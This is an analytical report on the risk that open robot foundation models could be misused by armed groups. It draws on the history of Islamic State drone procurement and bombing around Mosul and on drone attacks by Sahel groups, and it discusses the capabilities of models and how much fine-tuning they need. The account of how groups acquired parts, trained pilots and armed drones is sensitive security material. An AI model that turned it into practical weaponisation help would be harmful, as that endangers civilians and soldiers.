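# Open robot foundation models and misuse by armed groups: what the history of consumer drones shows

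## What is an open robot foundation model, and what can current ones do?

A robot foundation model is a large neural network, trained on varied data, that can control different robots on many tasks, usually after some further training. Developers call such a model open when they publish its trained parameters, so anyone can run and alter it on their own computers. Companies in the United States and China released several in the second half of 2026, mainly for warehouses, factories and households.

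Anyone can download an open model, including people no developer would accept as a customer. One worry is therefore that non-state armed groups (organisations that use violence and are not part of a state's forces, such as insurgencies, terrorist organisations and cartels) could use these models. The best-documented precedent is the consumer drone, which such groups have adapted since about 2014. How far that precedent applies to robot models depends partly on what the models can do, how much work it takes to adapt one to a new machine, and how often the adapted model succeeds.

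Robots existed for decades before foundation models. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on robots that run on foundation models, divides the field's history into three generations. The first industrial robots repeated movements that engineers had programmed. Second-generation robots planned their own movements from explicit mathematical models of their bodies and surroundings. Such a robot can find a collision-free path across a room, but nothing in its software connects the word "mug" with an object on a table. Third-generation robots use foundation models, which supply that connection.

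### From camera image to movement

The most common type is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a technical paper from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes in detail a VLA with a fairly typical design.

The model has two parts. The larger is a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from images and text which objects and relations words refer to. It converts the current camera images and an instruction, such as "put away the shoes", into a long series of numerical vectors. The smaller part, a diffusion transformer, takes those vectors and the robot's state, such as its current joint positions, and outputs an "action chunk", a short run of upcoming movements.

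The chunk starts out as random noise, which the network corrects in steps. During training, the software takes a recorded movement *a* and blends it with random noise *ε* in a proportion *τ* between 0 and 1:

blended movement = *τa* + (1 − *τ*)*ε*

The network is given the blend and trained to predict the direction from the noise to the recorded movement, which is *a* − *ε*. When the robot is working, there is no recorded movement, so the process starts with pure noise at *τ* = 0. The network predicts a direction, and the software moves the chunk one fifth of the way along it. After five such steps, *τ* reaches 1 and the chunk is a usable movement.

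Each arm movement in the chunk is a change in the gripper's position and orientation relative to where it is now. A slight forward movement is therefore represented by the same numbers on any arm, regardless of its joints and motors, so recordings from one robot can help train a model for another.

Conventional software handles the robot's other functions. Gong and colleagues divide a robot into seven components, and a VLA covers two of them, planning and choosing actions. Other modules process the sensor readings, turn the chosen action into motor commands that the body can perform, and carry them out. The cameras then take new images and the cycle repeats. Middleware passes messages between all of these components, and the robot may also use external communication links and cloud services. Someone who downloads a VLA therefore has an important part of a working robot but still lacks most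 of the other parts.

### World action models

A world action model predicts future video and the robot's actions together. According to NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, it is built from a video model, whereas a VLA is built from a model of images and language. In *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, published in the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu, the journalist 易 (2026) gives the example of a robot pushing a part into a slot. A VLA predicts how the arm should move, while a world action model also predicts what the camera will see once the part touches the slot.

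Video appeals to robot developers mostly as a source of training data. They have usually trained robots by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task while a computer records it. This is slow and expensive, and every hour of recording requires a robot. Video of people doing things is plentiful, and the Kempner Institute's *Large Video Planner* points out that a clip of someone opening a door already amounts to a plan for opening it.

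Runway, an American company known for video-generating models, tested whether web video can replace robot recordings in the first stage of training. In Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026), models first trained on web video placed objects with an average error of 16.1 centimetres after fine-tuning, compared with 16.0 for models first trained on video of teleoperated robots. Both errors are large, but their similarity matters because web video costs much less.

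NVIDIA, the chipmaker, used the same approach on a larger scale with GR00T 2, which it presented in November 2026. According to 易, the training data included about 403,000 hours of video filmed from a human point of view and 23,500 hours of robot teleoperation. As NVIDIA increased the amount of human video, average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70%. But 易 notes that a target robot still needs some general recordings of its own movements before the model fits its hardware.

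### Fitting a model to a new body

A model's embodiment is the particular body it controls, such as an arm, a humanoid or a wheeled vehicle. Fine-tuning means training a released model further on a small amount of new data to fit it to another robot or task. The minimum amount of data needed has changed quickly.

Xiaomi's team fine-tuned its model on four tasks that were new to it, including loading a washing machine and refilling a printer with paper. Using an average of less than ten hours of recordings per task, the model succeeded in 75% of attempts on real robots. π0.5, an earlier open model from the American company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 40% with the same data. Each model had ten attempts per task, so these figures are approximate. The newer world action models seem to need even less data. The robotics company Noble Machines taught its legged humanoid to handle warehouse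 planks from thirty minutes of examples, and the robot then cleared a disordered pile six times out of ten (O'Shei, 2026, *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics*). NVIDIA tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that the target robot had never performed. The average success rate was 40% with no examples and 95% after five demonstrations of each task, which amount to under three minutes of data according to 易.

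Those figures come from the developers themselves, who chose the tasks, and they mostly cover teaching a new task to a type of robot similar to those the model was trained on. Getting a model to work on robots in the first place took Xiaomi far more data. It pre-trained the model on over 100,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers that people carried around homes, shops and industrial sites. It then needed about 10,000 more hours, most of them from its own robots, to adapt the model to robots with arms and wheels.

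Xiaomi measured how much this earlier training helps by leaving it out. A version that skipped the gripper recordings and went straight to the robot data succeeded in 26% of attempts at household tasks in unfamiliar rooms, compared with 75% for a version trained first on 20,000 hours of gripper recordings. Few organisations could collect that much data themselves, but anyone who downloads the open weights gets the benefit of it.

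Fine-tuning takes much less computing than the original training. A method called LoRA saves memory and time by training only a small set of added parameters. Running the model is often harder, because a mobile robot has to carry and power its own computer. *Embodied AI with Foundation Models for Mobile Service Robots* (Lisondra, Benhabib and Nejat, 2025), a review of the field, lists onboard computing among four open challenges. Using remote servers often doesn't solve the problem, because connections drop and delays build up.

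Using a model also takes engineering work that demonstrations tend to hide. Someone has to connect the model's output to the robot's control software, mount and calibrate the cameras, record clean examples and test the result. Small changes in the setup can make the robot fail much more often. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) varied the conditions of two easy tasks in simulation. Changes in lighting hardly affected π0.5, which still succeeded at least 90% of the time. Shifting the robot's wrist camera reduced its success rate to 60%, and two older models did far worse. A team with robotics experience would probably find such a fault in an afternoon, but a team without it might not know where to look.

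### What a release contains

"Open" covers several things that a developer can publish or hold back separately. The weights are the trained parameters, a large file of numbers. Inference code loads the weights and runs the model. Training code lets others repeat or extend the training, but many developers publish only the part needed for fine-tuning. The data are the recordings used to train the model. Hardware designs, which are separate from the model, are the plans for a robot's body.

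Few releases include everything. Runway published weights, inference code and fine-tuning code for its model. Xiaomi's release covers the steps from post-training on real robots to deployment and includes code for benchmark tests, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). For GR00T 2, NVIDIA released 100,000 hours of human video before the weights. Companies are starting to open hardware too. The Decoder's *Nvidia bets big on physical AI at GTC Taipei* reports that NVIDIA's announcements included an open humanoid robot.

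The weights matter most for misuse because nobody can take them back once they are published. A company that runs a model on its own servers can close a user's account or switch the model off. Once it publishes the weights, every download is a complete working copy that needs no internet connection, sends no data to the developer, and fits on a portable drive. If Runway deleted its model from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such files, new downloads from that page would stop, but existing copies would remain. Releasing a safer version would not help much either, since nobody has to install it. Runway also has no legal way to recall the model, because the Apache 2.0 licence it chose is irrevocable by its own terms.

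### The open releases of late 2026

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 came out on 5 August. The paper describes versions with 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters and a training set made up almost entirely of examples of people and robots handling objects.

Unitree, the Chinese maker of humanoid and four-legged robots, followed on 10 September with UnifoLM-WLA-1.0, a foundation model for humanoids. 凤凰网's *宇树科技开源UnifoLM-WLA-1.0具身基座模型* (2026) reports that a single model carried out 64 tasks on real robots. Some were tabletop work, and in others the robot moved its whole body around to handle objects. The report gives no success rates, so it is better evidence of the model's breadth than of its reliability. The release is notable too because Unitree also sells the robots.

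Runway's Praxis-1, a world action model with 27 billion parameters, is the largest of the three. Runway announced it in September and published it on 11 November under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) lists the hardware it runs on, from data-centre processors down to Jetson Thor, an NVIDIA computer small enough for a robot to carry. Before the release, three partner companies had adapted it to a legged humanoid, an industrial arm and a two-armed warehouse robot. NVIDIA planned to publish the weights and code of GR00T 2 in December 2026, and already described the model as open in a press release of 1 December.

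The leading closed systems are general-purpose models rather than robot models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which customers can reach only through the company's servers, scores 74.8% on the RoboLab-120 benchmark, compared with 46.2% for Praxis-1. 易 reports that each round of Astra's computation takes 18.56 seconds, whereas a fast version of GR00T 2 predicts an action in about 124 milliseconds. A robot that waits 18 seconds between decisions can sort objects on a table but can't catch a falling one.

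### What the scores measure

RoboLab-120 runs entirely in simulation. Yang and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, built 120 tasks in which one robot arm with a simple gripper picks up household objects from a table and puts them somewhere else. A typical instruction is to put a white mug upside down on a yellow tray. Each model attempts every task ten times, so most scores are based on 1,200 episodes. The models in the original study were trained on recordings of real robots and not on any data from the simulator, which makes it harder to score well by memorising the test.

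Praxis-1 succeeded in 46.2% of its 1,200 episodes and π0.5 in 28.0%. With that many attempts, the gap is too wide to be luck. It is widest on the complex tasks, which involve several steps or difficult movements. Praxis-1 succeeded in 40.0% of episodes on those tasks and π0.5 in 13.5%.

Runway's announcement placed Praxis-1 ahead of every other world action model and every open-weight VLA. The field has moved since. On the leaderboard that NVIDIA maintains, as it stood on 5 December 2026, Praxis-1 ranked fifth:

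| Model | Parameters | Memory needed | Success on RoboLab-120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | not listed | not listed | 86.0% |
| SenseNova-RoboRSI | not listed | not listed | 57.1% |
| Lakeside | 5 billion | 27 GB | 51.0% |
| BiMind v0.5 | 8 billion | 30 GB | 49.2% |
| Praxis-1 | 27 billion | about 70 GB | 46.2% |
| FLUX 3 Action | 7 billion | 69 GB | 42.9% |
| π0.5 | 3.3 billion | over 8 GB | 28.0% |

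NVIDIA classes the top two as agentic language models. They use a newer approach in which a general AI agent writes code for the robot. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) calls this agentic robotics. Lakeside and BiMind v0.5 both beat Praxis-1 with less than a third of its parameters and less than half its memory, so the size of computer needed for a given level of skill is falling.

Yang and colleagues compared their simulation results with those from RoboArena, a project that tests models on physical robots, and the models ranked in the same order on both. This is encouraging but limited evidence that the scores carry over to real robots, since the comparison covered only four models, all older than Praxis-1. It also covered only the ranking, so a model that succeeds 46% of the time in simulation could do noticeably better or worse on a real robot.

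The benchmark uses only rigid objects, so it doesn't test handling of cloth, cables or bags. Few tasks require careful control of force, none is open-ended, and the arm stays in one place. Results also depend more than they should on wording. π0.5's score fell from 28.0% to 15.3% when Yang and colleagues made the instructions vaguer.

Praxis-1's other headline figure, 80.0% on SimplerEnv, also comes from simulation. SimplerEnv recreates scenes from existing robot laboratories and sets short tasks such as picking up a drinks can. Runway fine-tuned Praxis-1 for RT-1, a Google robot that was not in its training data, and compared it with Google's original policy for that robot, which scored 52.4%. This is decent evidence that the model adapts to a new arm. It is weaker evidence that the model can do difficult tasks, because the simpler tasks on SimplerEnv are close to solved. Wizwand's list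 of scores, *SOTA Robot Manipulation benchmarks and papers with code*, shows another model at about 98% on the can task alone.

Success rates are much lower on harder tests. *RoboDojo* (2026) combines 42 simulated tasks with 18 on three types of real robot, and includes tests of precision, memory and loosely worded requests. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the best results on the simulated part in its developers' comparison, with a success rate of 13.9% overall and 3.6% on the loosely worded requests. The same model succeeded in 75% of attempts at laundry, printer and packing tasks after it was given a few hours of examples of each. Current open models are fairly dependable at narrow tasks they have been trained to do, but unreliable at unfamiliar ones.

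### Made for handling objects

Almost everything above concerns hands and grippers. The output format of Xiaomi's model reflects this bias, since it covers movements for arms, a waist and a wheeled base, but not rotors. Lisondra and colleagues also excluded aerial robotics from their count of the literature on mobile service robots.

Small drones normally fly on separate autopilot software, which hobbyists and companies developed long before robot foundation models existed. An autopilot reads motion sensors and corrects the motors hundreds of times a second to keep the aircraft level. Even the fast version of GR00T 2 produces only about eight predictions a second, so a foundation model on a drone would have to set the course and leave the motors to the autopilot. A model trained to fold laundry has not been trained to set a drone's course.

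Some models are built for navigation, including Alpamayo 2 Edge, which NVIDIA announced on 1 December. It extends the company's self-driving software to industrial vehicles, humanoids, mobile robots and four-legged machines, all of which stay on the ground.

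## How did the Islamic State turn consumer drones into weapons?

The Islamic State is a jihadist organisation that seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, including the city of Mosul, and lost nearly all of them by the end of 2017. During that time, it became the first non-state armed group to bomb its enemies from consumer drones on a large scale. Most of these drones were quadcopters, the four-rotor aircraft that hobbyists use to take photographs. Anyone could buy the same aircraft, so the group's success depended on having buyers, workshops, pilots, munitions and places to work.

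The fullest public account is *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018), a study from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy. Court cases and investigations have since added to it and corrected parts of it.

### From hobby parts to bombing

The earliest purchases Rassler could document date from October 2014, but Danish evidence puts the start about a year earlier. *The Controller* (Albæk, Damsgård and colleagues, 2020) describes a network run by Basil Hassan, a Danish engineering graduate who had also begun pilot training. Between autumn 2013 and spring 2014, Hassan bought more than $120,000 worth of model aircraft parts, which friends in Denmark posted on to Turkey and Lebanon. Danish police later recovered the spreadsheet of purchases, which listed the accounts under the al-Bara' bin Malik Brigade, the unit that developed the Islamic State's drones.

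By August 2014 the Islamic State was using drones to prepare attacks. It published aerial footage of a Syrian army base that it had just stormed, and investigators found that a shop in Denmark had sold a camera used for the filming. Over the next two years, the group's publicly recorded drone use was mostly small-scale scouting and filming. In April 2016 an Iraqi sergeant brought down a quadcopter of a model that sold online for less than $1,000. Fortune's *Islamic State Ups Its Drone Fleet* (2016) counted it as at least the fifth Islamic State drone in 13 months that coalition forces had publicly acknowledged destroying.

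The Islamic State's drones caused their first deaths in October 2016, when Kurdish soldiers brought one down and took it back to their base to inspect it, and a bomb hidden inside killed two of them. The Combating Terrorism Center (2017) thought this trick would soon stop working, because soldiers would learn to leave fallen drones alone. The group's next method, dropping munitions from quadcopters, lasted longer. The US military reported such attacks on Iraqi troops in Mosul on 12 January 2017, and on 24 January the group released a video with nearly a dozen examples. The video was propaganda, edited to leave out any misses and the drones that Iraqi and American forces had shot down.

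The drone bombing grew quickly during the battle for Mosul and peaked in spring 2017. It continued in June near Raqqa, the group's Syrian headquarters, where a fighter told French journalists that two or three drones came every day and attacked 15 or 16 times by evening. By late September, drones were rarely seen in Iraq or Syria.

### What the figures count

The published figures measure different things, so they don't form a single series. Several come from Rassler, and others come from The Washington Times (2017) and Hennigan's Los Angeles Times report, *Islamic State's Drone Operation Faltering, But U.S. Commanders See Broader Danger Ahead* (2017).

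| Period | Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | about 1 a day | drones observed | US-led coalition, cited by Rassler |
| One day in early 2017 | 70 | drones in the air over 24 hours | General Raymond Thomas, quoted by Rassler |
| First half of February 2017 | more than 37, of which Iraqi media corroborated 10 | drone strikes | the group's own websites, reported by The Washington Times |
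| Around spring 2017 | 60 to more than 100 a month | bombing attacks | Rassler, citing press reports |
| September 2017 | 7 | drone sightings | US military task force, reported by Hennigan |

Rassler's range of 60 to more than 100 attacks a month at the spring peak is uncertain, because the two press articles he cites date from February. The group's own announcements are a poor check, since Iraqi television and news sites could corroborate only about a quarter of the strikes it claimed in February, though the uncorroborated strikes may still have happened.

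Thomas, who commanded US special operations forces, was describing an exceptional day. He recalled 12 drones overhead at one point but did not say how many of the 70 carried munitions. A fair measure of the decline compares one count of sightings with another. Hennigan reported seven sightings in September, down from more than 60 earlier, and both numbers came from the same task force.

Military officials believed that the drone bombs killed more than a dozen people in all. If there were at least 60 attacks a month at the peak, most of them killed nobody. Injuries were far more common, but the estimates conflict. Rassler writes of dozens of people hurt, whereas a surgeon in Mosul estimated in February 2017 that one hospital was receiving at least ten people injured by drone bombs every day. If the surgeon was roughly right, hundreds of people were injured within weeks, and the official death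 toll may also be too low.

American officers disagreed about how much the drones mattered. Colonel John Dorrian, the coalition's spokesman, said they had "limited operational effect" and would not change the outcome in Mosul, according to Bangor Daily News' *Use of weaponized drones by ISIS spurs terrorism fears* (2017). Thomas called them the most daunting problem of 2016 and said the Iraqi advance almost stopped on the day of the 70 drones. They can both be right, since Iraqi forces did retake Mosul, but the drones slowed them and made soldiers and residents watch the sky. Operators also used the drones to scout positions, film propaganda and help direct other weapons, which a count of bombs leaves out.

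### The four inputs

Rassler attributes most of the programme's growth to four inputs, one of which was simple engineering. The group added cheap parts to good consumer aircraft, whose makers had already solved the difficult problem of stable flight. When it ran out of one material, it used another. An industry specialist told the Combating Terrorism Center that the equipment on the group's shopping lists was something a "sophisticated high schooler could put together". Because the engineering was simple, the group needed few skilled staff and could easily replace lost aircraft. The programme was also cheap: according to files that journalists found in Mosul, the group spent thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment, while the Pentagon launched a $700 million programme to find countermeasures.

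The Islamic State's drone supplies came from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Nine companies in the United States and Canada sold parts and electronics to a network run by two Bangladeshi brothers. The other seven were retailers in countries such as Lebanon, Turkey and India, which investigators identified from nine captured drones. No company appears on both lists, and Rassler suspects that several networks were buying at once. The real number of suppliers was certainly higher. *Red Flags and Choke Points* (2020), published by Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons found in war zones, adds sellers in Germany and Britain to those that supplied the brothers' network.

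The Islamic State turned the supplies into a fleet through centralised manufacturing, though the best evidence for this concerns other weapons. Investigators who visited the group's factories around Mosul in 2016 found that it made rockets and mortars to common specifications, had its own quality inspectors and sent regular production reports to a central authority. Rassler uses this as a guide to how the group probably built its drones. The drone unit belonged to the same military manufacturing committee, but its workshops varied a good deal in size and sophistication.

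The fourth input was territory, and the other three depended on it. The cities that the Islamic State captured had factories, machine tools and stores of explosives and munitions. Engineers could experiment there and pilots could practise for years. The group also controlled crossings on the Turkish border, so goods that reached southern Turkey were already close to its territory.

### The brothers' companies

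Siful Haque Sujan and Ataul Haque Sobuj ran small technology companies in Wales with an office in Dhaka, Bangladesh. One of the companies sold till systems to restaurants. The FBI believes Sujan travelled to Raqqa in mid-2014. From October 2014 to August 2015 he bought drone parts, rocket electronics and counter-surveillance equipment through the companies, usually paying with PayPal and often using invented Western names. As far as Rassler could tell, the sales themselves were legal.

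Many of the parcels went to Şanlıurfa, a Turkish city about an hour's drive from a border town that the group held. Conflict Armament Research found that the delivery address belonged to a mobile-phone shop. The orders looked odd in other ways too. On a single day in March 2015, Sujan placed 12 identical orders with one company, worth more than $16,000 in total. Two months later, another supplier shipped $18,000 worth of camera-positioning equipment to Cardiff, and a car-hire company in Istanbul paid for it. Ordinary business rules occasionally stopped an order. One seller cancelled a sale of ten devices because it would only ship to the address registered with the PayPal account.

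The brothers' network is the best documented, but it was probably not the main source of the drones that later dropped bombs. According to an FBI agent who corresponded with Rassler, its purchases in this period probably served a project to counter American drones. Conflict Armament Research found that buyers got many of the quadcopters from ordinary retailers in scattered places, whereas a few bulk buyers ordered the chemicals for explosives.

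On 10 December 2015 a US air strike killed Sujan near Raqqa. Within days, police in Britain and Bangladesh arrested several associates, and federal agents in Maryland arrested a man the brothers had sent more than $8,000 for an attack in the United States. The operation removed the network's main buyer, shut the office in Dhaka and cut off a channel for sending money to supporters abroad.

The buying continued after Sobuj moved to Spain, where police say he set up a new company and went back to the same suppliers and contacts. The purchases shifted towards complete drones and parts for arming them, and a new firm in Dhaka employed many of the old staff. The evidence for this second phase comes largely from police statements, and the court record covers less. In 2020 a Spanish court jailed Sobuj for seven years for financing and supporting terrorism but cleared him of belonging to a terrorist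 group, according to BBC News' *Cardiff man jailed in Spain for terror offences*. Conflict Armament Research describes the offence as sending money to the man in the United States, and has no evidence that Sobuj knew how Sujan had used his PayPal account in 2015.

The case against the Danish network is more detailed. Turkish police arrested Hassan in April 2014, but Turkey released him that autumn, apparently in a prisoner exchange, and he returned to Syria. Between 2016 and September 2017, a Copenhagen Uber driver bought about $30,000 worth of drone computers and other parts for him. Danish police followed much of this through microphones in the driver's car and flat. In November 2019, a Copenhagen court convicted the driver and two other men of buying drones and parts for the Islamic State, as the Associated Press (2019) reported. All three denied knowing where the goods would end up, and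 the case went to appeal. Albæk and colleagues could not establish a firm link between Hassan's network and the brothers'.

Earlier arrests in Turkey may have hurt the brothers' network more than Sujan's death did. In July 2015 Turkish police arrested the owner of the phone shop in Şanlıurfa, two of his brothers and four other men. The American court records of Sujan's purchases end the following month. The timing could be a coincidence, and one of the arrested brothers told Conflict Armament Research that the shop had never sold anything to the Islamic State and that nobody there knew anything of Sujan. But a trusted delivery address near the right border crossing takes longer to replace than a company name, which a buyer can invent in an afternoon.

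### Forms, checklists and training flights

Vera Mironova, a researcher travelling with an Iraqi unit, collected 21 internal papers from the Islamic State's drone programme in a building the group had used near Mosul University. They seem to date from 2015. The Combating Terrorism Center sorted them into eleven equipment lists or purchase requests, six receipts or purchase forms, two permission documents and two reports that drone crews filled in after flights.

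The flight report was a standard four-page form. The crew used the first page to record the mission type, the people involved, the place and the route. The second page was a checklist for the aircraft and its equipment, and the third was a checklist for the tool case. The crew used the last page to record whether the mission had succeeded and could add notes, perhaps so that other crews could learn from what went wrong.

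Both completed reports describe training flights, one in Nineveh province and one in Saladin. The crews in both provinces used the same form, headed with the name of the al-Bara' bin Malik Brigade, which also appears in Hassan's spreadsheet. So by 2015 the group was training pilots in at least two provinces and sending the records to one office. The form listed six types of mission, two of them armed, which means the group was planning for armed flights at least nine months before a drone bomb killed anyone.

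The programme also had senior support. In October 2015 the governor of one of the group's provinces asked the manufacturing committee to give the local aviation unit whatever it needed. The equipment requests were for ordinary items such as action cameras, memory cards, GPS units and spare propellers. The only whole aircraft on the lists were fixed-wing model planes, not the quadcopters that made the programme famous about a year later. The group may not yet have settled on quadcopters, or another office may have ordered them.

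The papers name fighters from several countries who did the work, including two from Bangladesh. Two is surprisingly many, because the Center's records of more than 4,500 foreign fighters include only three Bangladeshis. The two may have had useful skills or known people already in the unit, or it may be chance. A Kurdish intelligence official told Albæk and colleagues that Hassan was in charge of training new pilots and keeping the group up to date on drone technology. The official also said that Kurdish forces collected more than 200 drones in Raqqa after they took the city.

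Twenty-one papers are a tiny sample of what such an organisation must have produced. They are good evidence that the group had a system for training and record-keeping, but they don't show how many pilots it trained, how long the training took or how well the crews followed the forms.

### Which input held the group back?

A group's binding constraint is the missing input that holds it back, so supplying any other input changes little. A group with a hundred drones and no pilots gains almost nothing from another hundred drones. Likewise, software that anyone can download helps a group a lot if software is what it lacks, but very little otherwise. The Islamic State's binding constraint seems to have changed at least twice.

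At first, around 2013 and 2014, a lack of skilled people probably limited the Islamic State's use of drones. The group could afford parts, which were on open sale, but few of its members could choose the right components, assemble a working aircraft and fly it. Hassan had an engineering degree and some pilot training, which helps to explain how the group was filming enemy bases by the summer of 2014.

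The gap between 2015 and late 2016 is harder to explain. The group already had aircraft, money, explosives, a training system and a form with a box for bombing missions, but its drones killed nobody until October 2016. It most likely lacked a method that crews could repeat reliably and enough practice to use it. Much of that is tacit knowledge, a skill that people learn by practice or from a teacher and that written instructions do not fully convey. Alternatively, the weapon may have been nearly ready for some time before the group had a pressing reason to use it. The battle for Mosul began in October 2016, and small bombs dropped from overhead are much more useful to a group defending a city street by street. We can't tell from the surviving papers which explanation is right.

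Unlike its consumer drones, the group's more ambitious projects could not be kept simple, and access to plans and outside programmers was not enough for them to succeed. From 2015 it tried to develop much larger jet-powered drones and an automated anti-aircraft system. It bought engine plans from an American hobby supplier and signed contracts with software and hardware companies that did not know who the customer was. In September 2017 a bomb-clearance team found a jet engine in a Mosul hospital complex. Conflict Armament Research judged from the engine's condition that technicians may have tried and failed to start it, and had found no physical evidence of a finished jet-powered drone.

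Once the method worked, in early 2017, the number of attacks presumably depended on how quickly the Islamic State could replace the aircraft it constantly lost, supply munitions and train replacement crews. No single supplier was essential, since the bombing peaked more than a year after the authorities had broken up the brothers' original network. Quadcopters were on sale in ordinary shops across the region, so other buyers could fill the gap.

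By the summer of 2017 the main limit on the Islamic State's drone programme was the loss of territory, along with the people and workshops it had sheltered. Drone sightings fell to seven in September, but police in Spain, Bangladesh and Denmark made their arrests only in the last ten days or so of that month. The purchasing networks were still active for most of September, so a lack of supply cannot explain the drop. Iraqi forces had retaken Mosul in July, and Raqqa was close to falling. Over the summer American aircraft had bombed drone depots, workshops and pilot schools and killed eight commanders who obtained, armed or distributed drones. Strikes in mid-September killed a drone developer and two men who manufactured and modified drones, and destroyed a workshop in eastern Syria, according to CENTCOM's *Strikes Kill ISIS Drone Experts* (2017).

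Coalition troops received more jammers and other defences in the same months, and the largest drone maker had set up a software no-fly zone over much of Iraq and Syria. Nobody can say exactly how much each of these contributed to the decline. Loss of territory is still the best single explanation, because it removed the pilots' bases, the workshops and the munitions stores at the same time.

Of the inputs it needed, the Islamic State could most easily count on having munitions, which other groups often struggled to get. *When Drones Attack*, a 2018 assessment by the private intelligence company Stratfor, argued that the difficulty of obtaining or making munitions would limit drone attacks elsewhere, even though drones had become easy to buy. Other limits have loosened since then. *On the Horizon* (Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage, 2025) argues that technical change and the war in Ukraine keep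 making it easier for armed groups to use drones in larger numbers, at higher speeds and over longer distances.

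## How did drone attacks spread to other armed groups?

Armed groups kept using drones after the Islamic State lost most of its territory in 2017. Colombian groups made their first recorded drone attacks in 2018, and groups in West Africa followed in 2023. By late 2026, monitors had counted hundreds of attacks in both Colombia and West Africa.

Much the same drones were on sale everywhere, so differences in skill help to explain why some groups began drone attacks years before others. Groups learned from teachers who had already carried out such attacks, from foreign sponsors who arranged or paid for help, from footage that other fighters had published, and from their own trial and error. Most groups learned in more than one of these ways, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

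According to Dass (2025), in *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack*, armed groups in at least nine African countries had acquired drones by October 2025. Few groups began by using them to drop bombs. The early adopters, from about 2020, used them to film propaganda and support ground attacks. The Islamic State's affiliate in Mozambique, for example, used drones to coordinate assaults on two towns in 2020 and 2021. Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, thinks this early stage gives a group time to experiment and may be a warning of attacks to come.

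At least 31 African states have also acquired drones, and some have used them heavily against insurgents. An analyst at the International Crisis Group told Dass that being attacked with drones may have persuaded groups in Mali and elsewhere to get their own.

### Mali and its neighbours

JNIM (Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin) and the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA) carry out most of West Africa's drone attacks. JNIM is al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. The FLA is a Tuareg-led separatist movement in northern Mali. Both fight Mali's army and the Russian paramilitaries who support it, and they sometimes attack together.

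In JNIM's first drone attack, in September 2023, one of its quadcopters dropped two bombs on a rival militia in central Mali, but neither exploded. Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues (2026) reported the attack for Reuters in *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones*, using records from ACLED, an organisation that tracks political violence. ACLED counted 187 JNIM drone attacks from 2023 to mid-November 2026.

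JNIM's use of drones grew slowly for a long time before most of the increase came in 2025. *Countering JNIM's Drone Proliferation in the Sahel* (Milnes and Lyammouri, 2025) tracked more than two dozen incidents up to mid-2025 and found that 82% had happened since March of that year. By mid-2025, JNIM had also carried out drone attacks in Burkina Faso and Togo. One attack in Togo killed five soldiers, and another on a training centre in Mali injured more than 30 recruits.

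The separatists' spokesman, Mohamed Elmaouloud Ramadane, told Reuters that Ukrainians trained members of the group outside Mali for 30 days in 2023. About ten months later, in July 2024, the group's dedicated drone unit first fought in a battle near the Algerian border.

On 2 November 2026 the Ukrainian foreign ministry rejected accusations from Mali and Niger that Ukraine "supports illegal armed groups" in the region. Ukraine's military and intelligence services did not reply to Reuters, whose reporters could not find out who had given the course. The FLA says no Ukrainians took a direct part in its operations.

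The main evidence for the course is therefore the group's own claim that it received the training. Analysts of the conflict also believe that Ukrainians helped, and Ukraine had a motive, since it openly attacks Russian forces in other parts of Africa. Ramadane's story has also been fairly consistent. In September 2024 he told French radio that the group had bought its own drones and spent ten months training a team, and he denied receiving any aircraft directly from Ukraine. This is consistent with the course if the Ukrainians taught the pilots and left the group to find its own equipment. Dass, however, mentions allegations that Ukrainian military intelligence also supplied drones.

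The separatists then improved faster than JNIM had. *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri, 2026) places them among the most advanced non-state drone users in the world. By June 2025 they were using first-person-view (FPV) drones, small drones steered by a pilot who sees through the aircraft's camera. In March 2026 they launched the region's most ambitious drone attack so far, sending about 25 drones in two waves against a military camp at Gao airport. A Russian air-defence system reportedly shot down 12 of them, and satellite images from the next day showed no major damage, so the attack may have achieved very little.

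It was still a large undertaking. Lyammouri estimated the preparation by adjusting published figures on pilot training in Ukraine for conditions in the Sahel, such as heat, dust and the lack of simulators. By this estimate, the 18 pilots needed about 8,600 hours of training, or nearly 480 hours each if they did all of it themselves. They also needed 180 practice drones, and a wider team of around 54 people supported them. Nobody observed the training, so these figures are rough, but even half as much training would take a small group far more effort than buying the aircraft.

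How JNIM learned is less clear. Colonel Hussein Ghulam, an officer linked to the separatists' drones, moved to JNIM in mid-2024, and Dass thinks he probably strengthened its programme. The big rise in attacks came some months later, which fits that account. But JNIM had already been using armed drones for most of a year when he arrived, and nobody has verified what he does there. Reuters could not establish whether JNIM had benefited from the separatists' training.

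Burkina Faso's government regularly publishes film of its drone strikes, and since early 2025 JNIM has released videos of its own attacks in a similar style. Milnes and Lyammouri interpret these videos partly as a challenge to the state's claim to control the air. The videos show that JNIM studied and copied how governments film and publicise drone strikes, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone in the group learned to fly drones by watching government strikes.

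JNIM's methods have changed little since mid-2025, according to Lyammouri, even though it attacks more often than any other group in the region. It prefers to drop bombs from reusable drones. Analysts told Reuters that JNIM increased its one-way attacks in 2026, but it had already used them in 2025.

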